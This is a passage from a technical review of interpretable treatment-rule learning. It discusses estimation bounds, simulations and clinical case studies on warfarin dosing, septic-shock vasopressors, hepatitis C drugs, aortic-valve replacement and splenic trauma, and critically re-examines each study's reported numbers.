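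Here each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and π is coded as +1 for treatment and −1 for no treatment. A class that can match every sequence of flips has a complexity of 1, and no class can exceed that. The theorem states that for rules with at most M boxes,

$$R_n \le \sqrt{1+\log 2}\,\cdot\sqrt{2M}$$

The right-hand side is 1.84 for one box and 4.11 for five. The bound is correct, but it exceeds 1 for every M, so even the class of all possible rules satisfies it. It also doesn't shrink as n grows, because the proof counts about $2^n$ possible boxes, one for each group of patients. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to n, which cancels the n in the denominator.

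The paper then concludes that the error shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, citing results for classes of bounded complexity. For a fixed M this conclusion is right, but it has to rest on the finite VC dimension of unions of M boxes. Many groups of patients share the same smallest box, and a box is fully described by two end points for each of the d characteristics. There are therefore at most $n^{2d}$ different boxes and about $n^{2dM}$ different rules. This number grows much more slowly than $2^n$, so for large enough n the class cannot produce every pattern of treatments, and its VC dimension is finite. Putting the smaller count into the same proof gives

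$$R_n \le \sqrt{\frac{4dM\log n}{n}}$$

which does shrink. (The VC argument also removes the logarithm.) Seven of the 12 characteristics in the HIV data are yes-or-no, which reduces the number of boxes further. With five boxes, the corrected bound is about 0.84 for the trial's 1,056 patients, 0.31 for 10,000 and 0.04 for a million. For a trial of this size, then, even the corrected bound guarantees very little.

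The rate also holds only when M is fixed, while the universal approximation theorem for box rules lets M grow as large as necessary. A hospital can't count on both results at once, because more boxes reduce the approximation error but increase the bound on estimation error.

### Weak effects and noisy data

Koch, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Weak Signals*, study experiments on digital services, where effects are tiny. They divide users into many small groups and assume each group's effect is about as large as its standard error. If the effects in different groups are unrelated, no method can learn the best rule. Even the best method's worst-case regret stays at about 0.17 standard errors per group, however many groups there are.

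Learning becomes possible if the treatment has similar effects on similar groups, because a method can then average across those groups. A tree averages within each leaf, and a kernel gives closer groups more weight. Wider averaging reduces the estimation error but blurs real differences, which increases the approximation error. The best balance depends heavily on the number of characteristics. If researchers assume only a limit on how steeply the effect can change, halving the worst-case regret takes about 16 times as many groups when there are two characteristics and about 16,000 times as many when there are 12.

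Koch and colleagues simulated 100 groups arranged by two characteristics. A plug-in rule that treated each group according to its own estimate chose the wrong treatment for 45% of groups and achieved only 14% of the best possible value. The best of the smoothed rules, a spline (a smooth surface) with nine terms, achieved 46%. Unlike the plug-in rule's class, the spline's class did not contain the best possible rule, but the resulting approximation error was much smaller than the reduction in estimation error. The spline's advantage may be smaller in practice, because Koch and colleagues used the true effects to set the amount of smoothing.

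Semenova, Rudin and co-authors make a related argument about prediction in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). Noisy data make flexible models less reliable, so analysts who test their models on held-out data tend to choose simpler classes. In these classes, a larger share of models performs about as well as the best one. This may help explain Rudin's observation that very different models often predict equally well. The argument probably applies even more strongly to treatment rules, since doubly robust scores are usually much noisier than ordinary outcomes.

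Noise makes it harder for a flexible method to outperform a simple class, but it does not reduce the simple class's approximation error. In the simulation by Koch and colleagues, the simpler rule performed much better than the more flexible one but still missed more than half of the possible value. If a hospital finds that a tree and a neural network perform equally well on 1,000 patients, the tree may be close to the best possible rule, or 1,000 patients may be too few to learn a better one.

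### Letting the data choose the class

The approximation error is unknown in advance, so analysts can try several classes and compare them on held-out patients. Ai and colleagues start with a series of classes, each containing the one before. They divide the data into, say, five parts, learn a rule in each class from four of them, and estimate its value on the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, then choose the class ℓ that maximizes the average estimate minus a penalty of $\log \ell/\sqrt{n}$, which discourages very large classes.

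Their guarantee covers regret against the best rule in the whole series, including rules that the simpler classes can only approximate. On average, this regret is at most

$$\min_\ell\Big\{\text{approximation error}_\ell + \text{estimation error}_\ell + \frac{\log \ell}{\sqrt n}\Big\} + \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

for large enough n. The method therefore does nearly as well as an analyst who knew both errors for every class and picked the best compromise. The guarantee doesn't reveal how large the regret is, because the approximation errors remain unknown.

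The best compromise between approximation error and estimation error depends on the sample size. In one example, the rules treat patients whose value on one characteristic is below a cut-off, and the cut-off falls or stays the same as a second characteristic rises. The restricted classes approximate this cut-off curve with straight pieces. Doubling the number of pieces halves the bound on approximation error but raises the bound on estimation error by about 41%. To balance the two bounds, the number of pieces should grow with the cube root of the number of patients, so a sample with a thousand times as many patients should use only ten times as many pieces.

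Ai and colleagues applied the method to 11,008 people from a randomised study of job training in the United States. The rules used years of education and previous earnings, and the objective was average earnings divided by their standard deviation, which rewards equality as well as income. The method chose the simplest of five classes of rules. With more people or a different objective, it might have chosen a more complicated one.

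Analysts need to use the penalty with care because its size does not depend on the units of the outcome. With 11,008 people, it is about 0.015 for the fifth class. That is 1.5 percentage points if the outcome is survival, enough to rule out a useful tree, but only 1.5 cents if the outcome is earnings in dollars. Ai and colleagues note that analysts can omit the penalty when they compare a limited number of classes, as a hospital would when choosing among trees of depth one to four.

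In two Netflix experiments with more than 15 million users each, Koch and colleagues chose the simplest model whose held-out value was within one standard error of the best. The selected rules, a tree in one experiment and a kernel in the other, did significantly better than giving everyone the same version of the service.

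## Regret measured where the best treatment is known

Ordinary hospital records show only the outcome of the treatment each patient received. In three kinds of data, researchers know or can calculate how every patient would have fared under every treatment. They can then work out a rule's value without propensities or an outcome model.

In a simulation, researchers write the formula that generates the outcomes, so they can calculate a learned rule's regret against the best possible rule. But the formula may not resemble any real disease.

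Warfarin records offer something similar for real patients. Doctors adjust the dose of this blood thinner until a patient's blood tests settle, so the record contains the dose that suited the patient. An analyst can check any rule against that dose, whatever dose the doctor tried first.

In a bacterial culture, a laboratory grows bacteria from a patient's sample and exposes them to each candidate antibiotic. This indicates whether drugs the patient never took would have stopped the infection. But a drug that works in a dish can still fail in a patient, and the data cover only patients whose doctors ordered a culture. Analysts also have to penalize the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, because otherwise the best rule may give everyone the strongest drug, which encourages resistance.

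### Hindsight sets a higher standard than the best rule

Knowing each patient's best treatment is not the same as knowing the best rule. Suppose that 100 infected patients have identical records, and that drug A would cure 70 of them and drug B the other 30. Someone with the laboratory results could choose correctly for all 100. A rule has to treat identical patients alike, so the best it can do is give everyone drug A. It then has zero regret against the best of all rules, even though 30 patients get the wrong drug. In general,

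$$E\big[\max_t Y(t)\big] \;\ge\; E\big[\max_t E[\,Y(t)\mid X\,]\big] = V(\pi^*)$$

The left side is the value of choosing with hindsight. Using it as the benchmark overstates every rule's regret by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference in regret between two rules.

In a simulation by Jo and colleagues, each patient has two characteristics, and the treatment effect is half the value of the first. The best possible rule therefore treats patients for whom that value is above zero. The outcomes also contain random errors with a variance of 0.1. Jo and colleagues learned rules from 500 patients and tested them on 10,000 others. Their most successful rule chose the treatment that was better for the patient in 77.1% of cases. If each patient's errors under the two treatments are independent, the best possible rule would also do so in only about 77% of cases, because of these errors.

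A tree with one question was right for about 75%. The two-point difference, which Jo and colleagues call the "price of interpretability", comes from learning the tree from limited data, not from the restriction to trees. The best rule is a tree that splits at zero, and zero was among the cut-offs they allowed.

The rule that beat the tree is also interpretable. It compares two linear formulas with three coefficients each, and these have the same form as the formulas that generated the data. A causal forest, which is hard to interpret, was right 73.1% of the time, slightly less often than the tree.

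### Box rules against a neural network

Tschernutter and colleagues used a much harder problem, the four-way design in which the treatment effect depends on the sign of the product of four characteristics. They simulated 10 datasets of 10,000 patients, learned rules from 250 patients in each, and calculated regret on all 10,000. A setting M of 1, 3, 5 or 10 limited the number of boxes in a box rule, the number of clauses in a list and the depth of a tree.

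The earlier calculation for this design shows how well boxes and trees could do with unlimited data:

| M | Regret with M boxes, one per group | Regret of the best tree of depth M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the experiment, box rules had lower regret than the other readable rules, and at the larger values of M they did about as well as a neural network. Lists and trees did only slightly better than an eligibility score, which can gain almost nothing in this design.

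Trees of depths five and ten can express the best rule, so their failure must come from how the program learned them. The program grew its trees greedily, so it chose the first three levels of questions more or less by chance. Lists cannot express the best rule, because their clauses could use at most two characteristics, so a better search would help them much less than it would help the trees.

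The experiment therefore doesn't show that boxes are a better class than trees. A fairer comparison would have included an exact search for the best tree of depth four, using the same scores. Tschernutter and colleagues also tried a program that doesn't grow trees greedily, on the simulation where the treatment helps patients inside a ring. Ten boxes had lower regret than its trees, which overfitted and did not improve with depth. But that program estimates outcomes and chooses treatments in the same tree instead of maximising doubly robust scores, and the comparison used only one simulated dataset.

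In the main experiment, Tschernutter and colleagues also gave every method the true outcome and propensity functions, which no hospital has. The only noise in a patient's score therefore came from the random error in the outcome. The treatment effect was +1 or −1 and this noise had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a score would have the wrong sign about once in three million patients. In the earlier example of 200 identical patients, nearly half of the scores had the wrong sign. The simulation tests whether a method can find a complicated rule from clean examples, which is much easier than finding one in hospital records.

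A rule that matches the neural network may still be far from the best rule. With 250 patients, each of the eight groups that need treatment contains about 16. A learned box fits tightly around its training patients, and the smallest box around 16 randomly placed patients spans about 88% of the group's range on each of the four characteristics, so it covers only about 60% of the group's region (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.6). Even if the search found all eight boxes, about 40% of the patients who need treatment would fall outside them, for a regret of roughly 0.2.

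When Tschernutter and colleagues made the treatment effect depend on two characteristics instead of four, lists and shallow trees could express the best rule. The readable methods other than box rules improved, and lists overtook box rules, but trees and scores did not. The researchers attribute the box rules' falling behind lists to their unfinished search for boxes.

The tight sides of the boxes are probably part of the explanation too. Each of the two boxes would surround about 62 training patients and miss around 12% of the patients who need treatment. A list clause such as "if the first value is below zero and the second is above zero" has no outer edge, so it misses nobody at the extremes. Analysts could reduce these misses by extending the outer sides of each box into regions where they have no evidence against treatment.

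Box rules also had little advantage over a score when a simple boundary separated patients who needed treatment from those who did not. In a simulation with two characteristics and 1,000 training patients, this boundary was a gentle curve. A score already did well, and allowing more than three boxes brought no further improvement because the rules began to overfit.

### Warfarin doses from a published formula

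Jo and colleagues also used the records of 4,386 warfarin patients collected by an international consortium. They learned rules from 3,000 of them and tested the rules on the other 1,386. Each rule assigns a patient a low dose (up to 3 mg a day), a medium dose or a high dose (at least 7 mg a day). The outcome is 1 if the assigned category is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a rule's regret is essentially the share of patients who get the wrong category. Giving a low dose to someone who needs a high one counts the same as missing by one category.

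Although the records contain stable doses, Jo and colleagues did not use them as the right answers. They calculated each patient's right dose from a formula that the consortium published in 2009, and added a very small random error. The formula predicts the square root of the weekly dose W in milligrams. Its main terms are

$$\sqrt{W} = 5.60 - 0.26\,(\text{age in decades}) + 0.0087\,(\text{height in cm}) + 0.0128\,(\text{weight in kg}) - \text{genetic terms} + \dots$$

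For a 65-year-old who is 170 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, and to whom none of the other terms apply, the formula gives 6.1 mg a day, a medium dose. If the patient has two copies of a common variant of the gene VKORC1, the dose falls to 3.3 mg, just inside the medium range. An 85-year-old with the same variant, height and weight gets 2.7 mg, a low dose.

The formula is itself a readable rule, a weighted sum with two cut-offs, and it has almost no regret in this test because it generated the right answers. The test therefore measures what patients lose when the rule has to be a shallow tree, which can only approximate a weighted sum in steps, rather than what they lose when doctors insist on a readable rule of any kind. Real patients' stable doses also vary much more around any formula than the doses in this test do, so the percentages below are probably higher than a hospital could achieve.

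Jo and colleagues varied how past doctors had chosen doses. In one version, each patient got one of the three categories at random. In the other two, doctors followed copies of the formula whose coefficients were off by up to 6% or 11%, and they chose correctly for roughly 60% to 90% of patients. The table gives the percentage of test patients who got the right category. Its last column is approximate because it is calculated from averages over all three versions.

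| Rule | Past doses random | Past doses mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth two | 84.5 | 77.5 |
| Tree of depth three | 86.0 | 80.7 |
| Tree of depth four | 87.3 | 83.5 |
| Causal forest, tuned | 86.2 | 74 |
| Best plug-in rule | 90.2 | 80.5 |

The plug-in rule fits a separate outcome model for each of the three doses and chooses the dose with the best predicted outcome. The models were random forests and logistic regressions. Jo and colleagues estimate that the rule needs about 100,000 parameters, compared with seven for a tree of depth two. Giving everyone the most common dose category would be right for about 63% of patients. When past doses were assigned at random, the smallest tree achieved about four-fifths of the plug-in rule's improvement over that policy, and the tree of depth four achieved about nine-tenths.

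The two larger trees may not be the best of their depth, because the solver ran out of time. On average, it proved only that the best possible training scores were at most about 8% higher at depth three and 6% higher at depth four. The faster program by van der Linden and colleagues can search trees this deep, although a tree with a higher training score won't necessarily do better on new patients.

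### What happens when past doctors chose well

Every method did worse when past doctors had mostly chosen the right dose, because records are most informative where doctors disagree. If nearly everyone who needs a low dose gets one, all the evidence about the alternatives comes from the few exceptions. Accuracy fell most for depth-two trees that used propensity weighting, because they gave those few patients very large weights. These trees chose the right dose for 73% of patients, compared with 76% for trees that used an outcome model and slightly less than 80% for trees that used doubly robust scores.

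The ranking of readable and flexible rules also changed. The plug-in rule was 2.9 points ahead of the tree of depth four when past doses were random, but about three points behind it when doctors had chosen well. The plug-in rule's accuracy also varied much more across all the runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points compared with 3.5 for the tree, so it must have done very badly in some of them.

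One plausible reason the trees did better is that they average over all the patients in a leaf, while the plug-in rule relies on each patient's own predictions, which may be poor for rarely given doses. But the trees were also trained on doubly robust scores, which correct some of the outcome models' errors. The plug-in rule used the outcome models alone. Jo and colleagues did not train a flexible rule on the same scores, so part of the trees' advantage may come from the scores.

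They also chose the outcome models by comparing predictions with the true outcomes of the whole population, including outcomes under doses that patients had not received. A hospital could not do this, and would sometimes choose worse models. Such choices can matter a lot. Averaged over the three versions, the causal forest was right for 78% of patients after tuning and only 61% with untuned settings.

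Two older tree methods, which estimate outcomes by comparing treated and untreated patients within each leaf, did worse than giving everyone the same dose. They chose the right dose for about half of the patients when doctors had chosen well. In Jo and colleagues' simulation with two characteristics, the same methods chose the right treatment for about 70% of patients when past treatment was random, but only about 50% when doctors had chosen correctly at least three-quarters of the time. The tree based on doubly robust scores stayed close to 75% throughout.

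Doctors who usually choose badly cause a similar shortage of evidence. Patil, Hoppe and Mintz (2024), in *Applications of 0-1 Neural Networks in Prescription and Prediction*, varied the share of correct past decisions from 10% to 90% in a simulation. Their causal forest did worse at both extremes than when past treatment was random.

### Small networks and badly coded trees

Patil and colleagues mainly tested a kind of neural network that is less opaque than most. Each hidden unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A network with three such units sorts patients into at most eight groups, so someone could print it as three scores and a table with eight rows. A network with ten units can have up to 1,024 groups, which would make the printout of little use. Patil and colleagues trained networks of both sizes with a mixed-integer solver, for up to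 an hour each.

Their first simulation uses the same treatment effect as Jo and colleagues' but a tenth of the error variance, which raises the highest accuracy any rule can reach to about 91%. The best trees chose the right treatment for around 90% of patients. The networks matched or beat them, by at most about one percentage point.

The trees' accuracy then fell to about 70% when Patil and colleagues changed how they coded the characteristics. In both versions, they divided each characteristic into ten equal groups. In the successful version, they recorded whether a value was, for example, in the third group or lower, and in the other, only whether it was in the third group.

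With the second kind of question, a tree of depth two can separate at most two of the ten groups from the rest. Half of the groups need treatment, so the tree must give at least three groups the wrong treatment. After allowing for random errors in the outcomes, the best such tree should be right for about 70% of patients, which is what the experiment found. The treatment effect was the same in both versions, and one question in the right form would have been enough. A hospital that saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that it needed a neural network to choose treatments.

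In two further simulations, with 10 and 20 characteristics, the treatment was never harmful on average, so the best rule was to treat everyone. The networks and the causal forest learned this rule, which was right for about 85% and 95% of patients in the two simulations. They could not do better because some patients had no expected benefit, and which treatment turned out better for them depended only on random error. Doubly robust trees of a suitable depth learned the same rule with the larger training set of 500 patients. Trees of depth one had higher peak accuracy than trees of depth two because an extra question could only lead the tree to withhold treatment from someone.

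### The measured gaps

The next table compares the best readable rule with the best flexible rule in each test. The small yes-or-no networks count as flexible. The table omits the linear plug-in rule from Jo and colleagues' simulation because that rule is readable. The percentages are shares of patients who got the right treatment.

| Test | Training patients | Best readable rule | Best flexible rule | Lead of the flexible rule |
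|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way interaction | 250 | Box rule, up to 10 boxes | Neural network | About zero |
| One characteristic matters, noisy outcomes | 500 | Tree of depth one, 75.3% | Causal forest, 73.1% | −2.2 points |
| One characteristic matters, little noise | 100 or 500 | Tree of depth one or two, about 90% | Yes-or-no network | At most about 1 point |
| Treatment never harmful on average | 500 | Tree that treats everyone | Yes-or-no network or causal forest | Zero |
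| Warfarin, past doses random | 3,000 | Tree of depth four, 87.3% | Plug-in rule, 90.2% | 2.9 points |
| Warfarin, past doses mostly right | 3,000 | Tree of depth four, 83.5% | Plug-in rule, 80.5% | About −3 points |

These gaps may be small partly because the simulations favour readable rules. In three of the four, the best rule is a single cut-off or "treat everyone", so a readable rule can't lose anything through approximation error. The fourth requires a complicated rule, but that rule consists of exactly eight boxes, which is about as favourable a shape as a box method could have.

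The warfarin test suits readable rules in another way, because a published weighted sum generated the right answers. It is still the most useful of these tests for judging trees, since no shallow tree can match that sum exactly. In this test, the choice of depth mattered more than the choice between a tree and a flexible model. With random past doses, the plug-in rule's lead over the tree shrank from 5.7 points at depth two to 2.9 at depth four. A depth-four tree can have 16 leaves, which take longer to check than the four in a depth-two tree, but a committee could still read them all.

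These comparisons date from 2021 to 2024. Simpler rules also did better on noisy data in the 2026 simulations by Koch and colleagues, though even the best of those rules fell far short of the best possible one. A readable rule and a flexible one can perform similarly because both are nearly perfect, as in the simulation with little noise, or because both are far from perfect.

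## Readable rules tested on patient records

Researchers can't calculate regret from ordinary hospital records, but they can run three weaker checks. They can estimate a rule's value on held-out data, compare it with the value of giving everyone the same treatment, and repeat the analysis at another hospital.

Researchers who have few patients often hold out one fifth of them at a time, as Ai and colleagues did to choose a class of rules. The resulting value is an average over five slightly different rules, and the published rule may differ from all of them. This check detects overfitting but not unmeasured confounding, because doctors chose the held-out patients' treatments for the same unrecorded reasons.

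The comparison with a single treatment for everyone matters because an improvement over current practice has two parts:

$$V(\hat\pi) - V(\text{practice}) = \big[V(\text{best single treatment}) - V(\text{practice})\big] + \big[V(\hat\pi) - V(\text{best single treatment})\big]$$

A hospital can get the first part by giving its doctors a one-line instruction. The second part comes from the rule's questions about patients.

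### A depth-two tree for septic shock

Zhang and colleagues made all three kinds of check in their study of septic shock. After exclusions, the study included 2,415 intensive care patients, all of whom had started norepinephrine. Doctors gave 1,394 of them norepinephrine alone, added vasopressin for 683, and added epinephrine for 338. The outcome was death in hospital within 14 days.

The researchers used policytree to find the best tree of depth two, with at least 5% of the patients in every leaf. The tree first splits patients by their highest dose of blood-pressure drugs in the six hours before shock began, converted to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine.

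| Highest earlier dose (µg/kg/min) | Second question | Recommendation | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 or less | Aged 60 or under | Norepinephrine alone | 401 |
| 0.16 or less | Over 60 | Add epinephrine | 792 |
| Above 0.16 | Mean arterial pressure 57 mmHg or less | Add vasopressin | 440 |
| Above 0.16 | Mean arterial pressure above 57 mmHg | Add epinephrine | 782 |

A doctor could memorise this tree. It recommends epinephrine for 65% of the patients, whereas doctors gave it to 14%. These are the estimated death rates:

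| Rule | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' own choices | 47.3% |
| Norepinephrine alone for everyone | 46.7% |
| Added vasopressin for everyone | 48.3% |
| Added epinephrine for everyone | 37.0% |
| Tree, on the patients used to choose it | 27.9% |
| Tree, held out | 37.9% |

On the patients used to choose it, the tree seems to save 19.4 more lives per hundred than clinicians' choices. The held-out estimate is 9.4, so more than half of the apparent improvement was overfitting. Even a tree with four leaves could overfit because the program chose it from an enormous number of possible trees, using 24 characteristics and very noisy scores.

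Little of the remaining improvement comes from choosing the drug by dose, age and blood pressure, as the tree does. Giving everyone epinephrine would save an estimated 10.3 lives per hundred, 0.9 more than the tree. That difference is far too small to show that the tree is worse, since the 95% interval for mortality under the all-epinephrine rule alone runs from 29.4% to 47.6%. But these estimates give no sign that tailoring the drug in this way helps anyone.

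Zhang and colleagues get this comparison backwards in their discussion. They write that the all-epinephrine rule "underperformed" clinicians, citing 37.01 against 47.31. Both figures are death rates, so the rule did better, as their own table shows. The mistake affects their argument, because they attribute the blanket rule's supposed failure to patients responding differently to the drugs.

The estimated death rate of 47.3% for clinicians is puzzling. The value of current practice is the average outcome in the records, which can be calculated without a model, and the crude death rates of the three groups average about 43.5%. The researchers adjusted for patients who moved to other hospitals, which may explain part of the gap. If 43.5% is closer to the truth, the tree's held-out advantage over clinicians could be 5.6 points instead of 9.4, unless the same error also raised the estimate for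 the tree.

### A different first question in most resamples

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the search on 2,000 resamples, each drawn at random with replacement from the original patients. The most common first question appeared in only about 20% of the resulting trees.

Some of this instability may be harmless. The 24 characteristics included several measures of the same drug dose, and a tree that uses the average dose instead of the highest might treat most patients the same way. Quite different trees can also have similar values. But a committee that reviews the published tree sees only one of the many trees that almost the same data could have produced. The held-out estimate doesn't establish whether this particular tree is good, because it averages over trees learned from different subsets of the patients.

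### Epinephrine in a second database

The researchers then reran their analysis on 568 patients from another intensive care database, 71 of whom had received epinephrine. The table shows the estimated change in mortality, in percentage points, from adding epinephrine to norepinephrine. "Dose" is the dose of blood-pressure drugs when shock began.

| Patients | First database | Second database | 95% interval in the second |
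|---|---|---|---|
| All | −9.7 | +0.7 | −26 to +28 |
| Dose below 0.25 | −10.9 | −13.7 | −48 to +9 |
| Dose 0.25 or above | −8.3 | +23.8 | −19 to +91 |
| Aged 65 or over | −16.7 | −4.1 | −38 to +26 |

The overall effect changed sign in the second database, which removed the best evidence for giving epinephrine to everyone. The intervals are too wide for the second database to refute the first result, but it provides almost no support for it. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the patients on low doses, for whom both databases suggest a benefit. They chose this group in advance, which makes the agreement somewhat more convincing, though neither estimate is statistically significant.

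The figures for higher doses are more worrying. The tree recommends epinephrine for many patients already on substantial doses, and data from the second database suggest that the drug might harm them.

### What reading the septic-shock tree revealed

Even without these statistics, doctors can question the tree's second row, which recommends epinephrine for patients over 60 on low doses. Zhang and colleagues point out that this conflicts with what is known about the drug's safety. In a recent meta-analysis of randomised trials, epinephrine caused more heart attacks and more loss of blood flow to the limbs than other drugs of its type. Older patients are more likely to have diseased arteries, and more than half of the patients who received epinephrine in the first database already had heart failure.

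A patient who had a heart attack because of epinephrine but was alive after 14 days counts as a success, so a held-out estimate based on the same outcome can't reveal the problem. A doctor who reads the tree can still object to it.

The objection gives doctors a specific reason to want a trial before they follow the tree, but it doesn't prove the recommendation wrong. The estimated benefit was largest in older patients, and a drug can cause heart attacks and still save lives overall. The researchers describe the tree as a source of hypotheses, not as a rule for treating patients.

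### Twenty-five leaves for hepatitis C

Unlike the septic-shock study, *Policy Learning With Observational Data* (Langevin, 2026) compares its tree with an unrestricted rule. The data are 1,232 records from Canadian patients who had both HIV and hepatitis C. Of these, 487 are from untreated patients and the rest are from patients who took one of three antiviral drugs, Harvoni, Epclusa or Mavyret. The outcome was whether the patient cleared the hepatitis C virus.

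Langevin used 146 characteristics to sort the patients into four groups, then estimated the effect of each drug in each group. The unrestricted rule gives each patient the drug with the largest estimated effect in their group. Few clinics could collect 146 characteristics before writing a prescription, so Langevin also fitted a decision tree that predicts a patient's group from blood tests and liver stiffness. The simplest tree that could identify all four groups had 25 leaves and classified each patient with at most seven questions. It put 19.7% of patients in the wrong group.

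When price is ignored, the unrestricted rule recommends Mavyret for 118 patients and Harvoni for the other 1,114. The tree recommends Mavyret for only two. According to the model, following the tree would lead to about 12 fewer cures, or roughly one per hundred patients. It would also cost CAN$3.13 million more, because a course of Harvoni costs CAN$67,000 and a course of Mavyret CAN$40,000.

The tree's 25 leaves add very little, since giving everyone Harvoni would lead to the same prescription for all but two of the 1,232 patients. Losing one cure per hundred patients does seem a small sacrifice for readability.

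The calculation measures how well the tree copies the model, with each copying error converted into lost cures. It can't show how the two rules would perform in practice, because it uses the same patients for learning and evaluation and assumes the model's four groups and their estimated effects are correct. Under that assumption, the tree could at best have tied with the unrestricted rule.

The gap is wider when the health service limits what it will pay. Langevin looked for spending limits at which a rule would both save money and cure more patients than doctors' actual prescriptions, allowing for patients who don't finish their treatment. The unrestricted rule did both at any limit from CAN$945 to CAN$1,800 for each percentage point added to a patient's chance of a cure, but the tree did both only between CAN$910 and CAN$925. Because that range is so narrow, a small change in drug prices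 could eliminate the tree's advantage.

Using a causal forest, a more flexible model, made little difference. With no limit on cost, it chose the same drug as the four-group model for 96.3% of the records.

Langevin rejects doubly robust scores, partly because every patient who recovered without treatment had a score that favoured no treatment. But individual scores normally behave this way, as in the earlier example of 200 identical patients, so this isn't a good reason against using them to choose a tree.

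### Rare deaths and noisy scores

A better argument against scores applies when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 3% of infants die, that health insurance makes no difference, and that a quarter of families have it. If the models are correct, each insured infant's death adds 0.97/0.25 = 3.88 to the total used to evaluate insurance, while each insured survivor subtracts 0.03/0.25 = 0.12. One death therefore outweighs 32 survivors, and the questions in a tree may end up fitting a handful of deaths.

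In *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, Hatamyar and Kreif (2023) studied this problem in simulations before applying the methods to subsidised health insurance and infant mortality in Indonesia. Depth-two trees learned from doubly robust scores always did worse than plug-in rules.

The researchers then learned trees from the estimated effects, and these always did better than the trees learned from scores. When effects varied more between people, they often did better than the plug-in rules too. Some of the loss in performance that seemed to come from making the rules readable was therefore due to noisy scores, not the limit of two questions. This fits Huang and colleagues' argument that a flexible model can smooth out noise before anyone fits a tree.

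Hatamyar and Kreif also suggest calculating a rule's value from the estimated effects, because in most of their simulations this came closer to the true value than using scores did. The danger with real records is that if the model wrongly estimates that insurance helps a group, the tree will recommend insurance for that group, and the calculation will then count the same wrong estimate as a benefit of the rule.

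### The HIV values are not held out

Tschernutter and colleagues published estimated values for the rules they learned from the ACTG 175 trial of HIV drugs. With signs reversed so that higher is better, they are:

| Rule | Limit of 1 | Limit of 3 | Limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box rule (limit on boxes) | 0.0353 | 0.0433 | 0.0540 |
| Tree (limit on depth) | 0.0326 | 0.0326 | 0.0349 |
| Neural network (no such limit) | 0.0340 | | |
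| Eligibility score (no such limit) | 0.0021 | | |

The five-box rule scores well above the neural network, but the paper defines these scores as the quantity that the box method optimises when it chooses a rule, and it describes no separate test patients for them. If the search is complete, allowing more boxes can never lower this quantity, even if the extra boxes fit only noise. The steady rise from one box to five could therefore reflect either a better rule or an overfitted one.

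The table therefore can't show that the box rule would do better than the network for new patients. The lack of held-out values is a missed opportunity, because values from a randomised trial would have been free of confounding.

### Eighteen deaths and an aortic-valve tree

When the aortic valve becomes severely narrowed, doctors can replace it through open-heart surgery or through a catheter. In *An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR*, Stoumpou, Tysarowski and colleagues (2025) learned a decision tree that chooses between the two. They started with 1,352 patients at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, kept the 372 who had the necessary CT measurements, and matched 118 surgical patients with 118 similar catheter patients. They then tested the tree on 305 patients at St. Vincent's Hospital, also in Connecticut.

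The tree has five leaves. It uses the heart's pumping strength, two measurements of the heart's anatomy from CT scans, and albumin, a blood protein that tends to be low in frail patients. The next table gives the numbers of deaths and patients in each leaf, calculated from the published percentages.

| Leaf and recommendation | Hartford, surgery | Hartford, catheter | St. Vincent's, surgery | St. Vincent's, catheter |
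|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: surgery | 0 of 18 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 9 |
| 2: catheter | 1 of 16 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 3: catheter | 1 of 9 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 2 | 14 of 60 |
| 4: surgery | 1 of 47 | 5 of 49 | 1 of 23 | 20 of 165 |
| 5: catheter | 5 of 28 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 34 |

At Hartford, the recommended treatment had the lower death rate in every leaf. This is weak evidence, because the researchers used these same patients to choose the tree, and only 18 of them died. In leaves 2 and 3, the whole difference comes from a single death.

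They also chose the tree in a questionable way. They tried several and picked the one with the highest average of two percentages: how often it recommends the other treatment for patients who died, and how often it recommends the same treatment for patients who survived. This rewards a tree for reversing decisions that preceded a death, much like the shortcut that *Policy Learning I* warns against.

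Stoumpou and colleagues estimate that the tree would reduce five-year mortality by a relative 20.2% at Hartford and 13.8% at St. Vincent's, or about 1.5 and 1.8 fewer deaths per hundred patients. At Hartford, giving everyone the same treatment changed estimated mortality by no more than 1.4% in either direction. Unlike in the septic-shock study, choosing treatments by the tree's splits appears to work better than treating everyone alike, but the Hartford estimate does not come from held-out patients.

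The St. Vincent's test relies heavily on Hartford data, so it is not independent confirmation. St. Vincent's had no CT measurements, so the researchers filled them in with a model fitted to Hartford patients. They also used Hartford's outcome models to estimate how many lives the tree would save. If those models overestimate the benefit of surgery for some group, the same error will affect the results at both hospitals.

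A second estimate, based on actual outcomes, suggests a 43% reduction at St. Vincent's. For each patient who did not receive the recommended treatment, it substitutes the average outcome of patients in the same leaf who did. In leaf 4, this assigns 165 catheter patients the death rate of 23 surgical patients, one of whom died. In leaf 1, nine catheter patients are assigned the outcome of one surgical patient, who survived. Doctors at St. Vincent's tended to choose the catheter for higher-risk patients, so at least part of the estimated reduction probably reflects the surgical patients' lower risk rather than the effect of surgery.

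### Splenic injuries and 21 embolizations

*Using Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Management of Blunt Splenic Trauma* (Panossian, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covered far more patients than the previous study. It used an American registry with 54,345 adults whose spleens had been injured by a blow or a crash. Doctors observed 83.8% of them without a procedure on the spleen, removed the spleen in 13.1%, and used embolization in 3.1%. In embolization, a doctor threads a catheter into the artery that feeds the spleen and blocks the artery to stop the bleeding.

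The researchers learned one tree for patients with a systolic blood pressure below 70 mmHg on arrival and another for everyone else. Both use the shock index, the heart rate divided by the systolic pressure.

| Systolic pressure | Patients | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Shock index below 1.551 | Embolize |
| Below 70 | Shock index 1.551 or above, no transfusion within an hour | Embolize |
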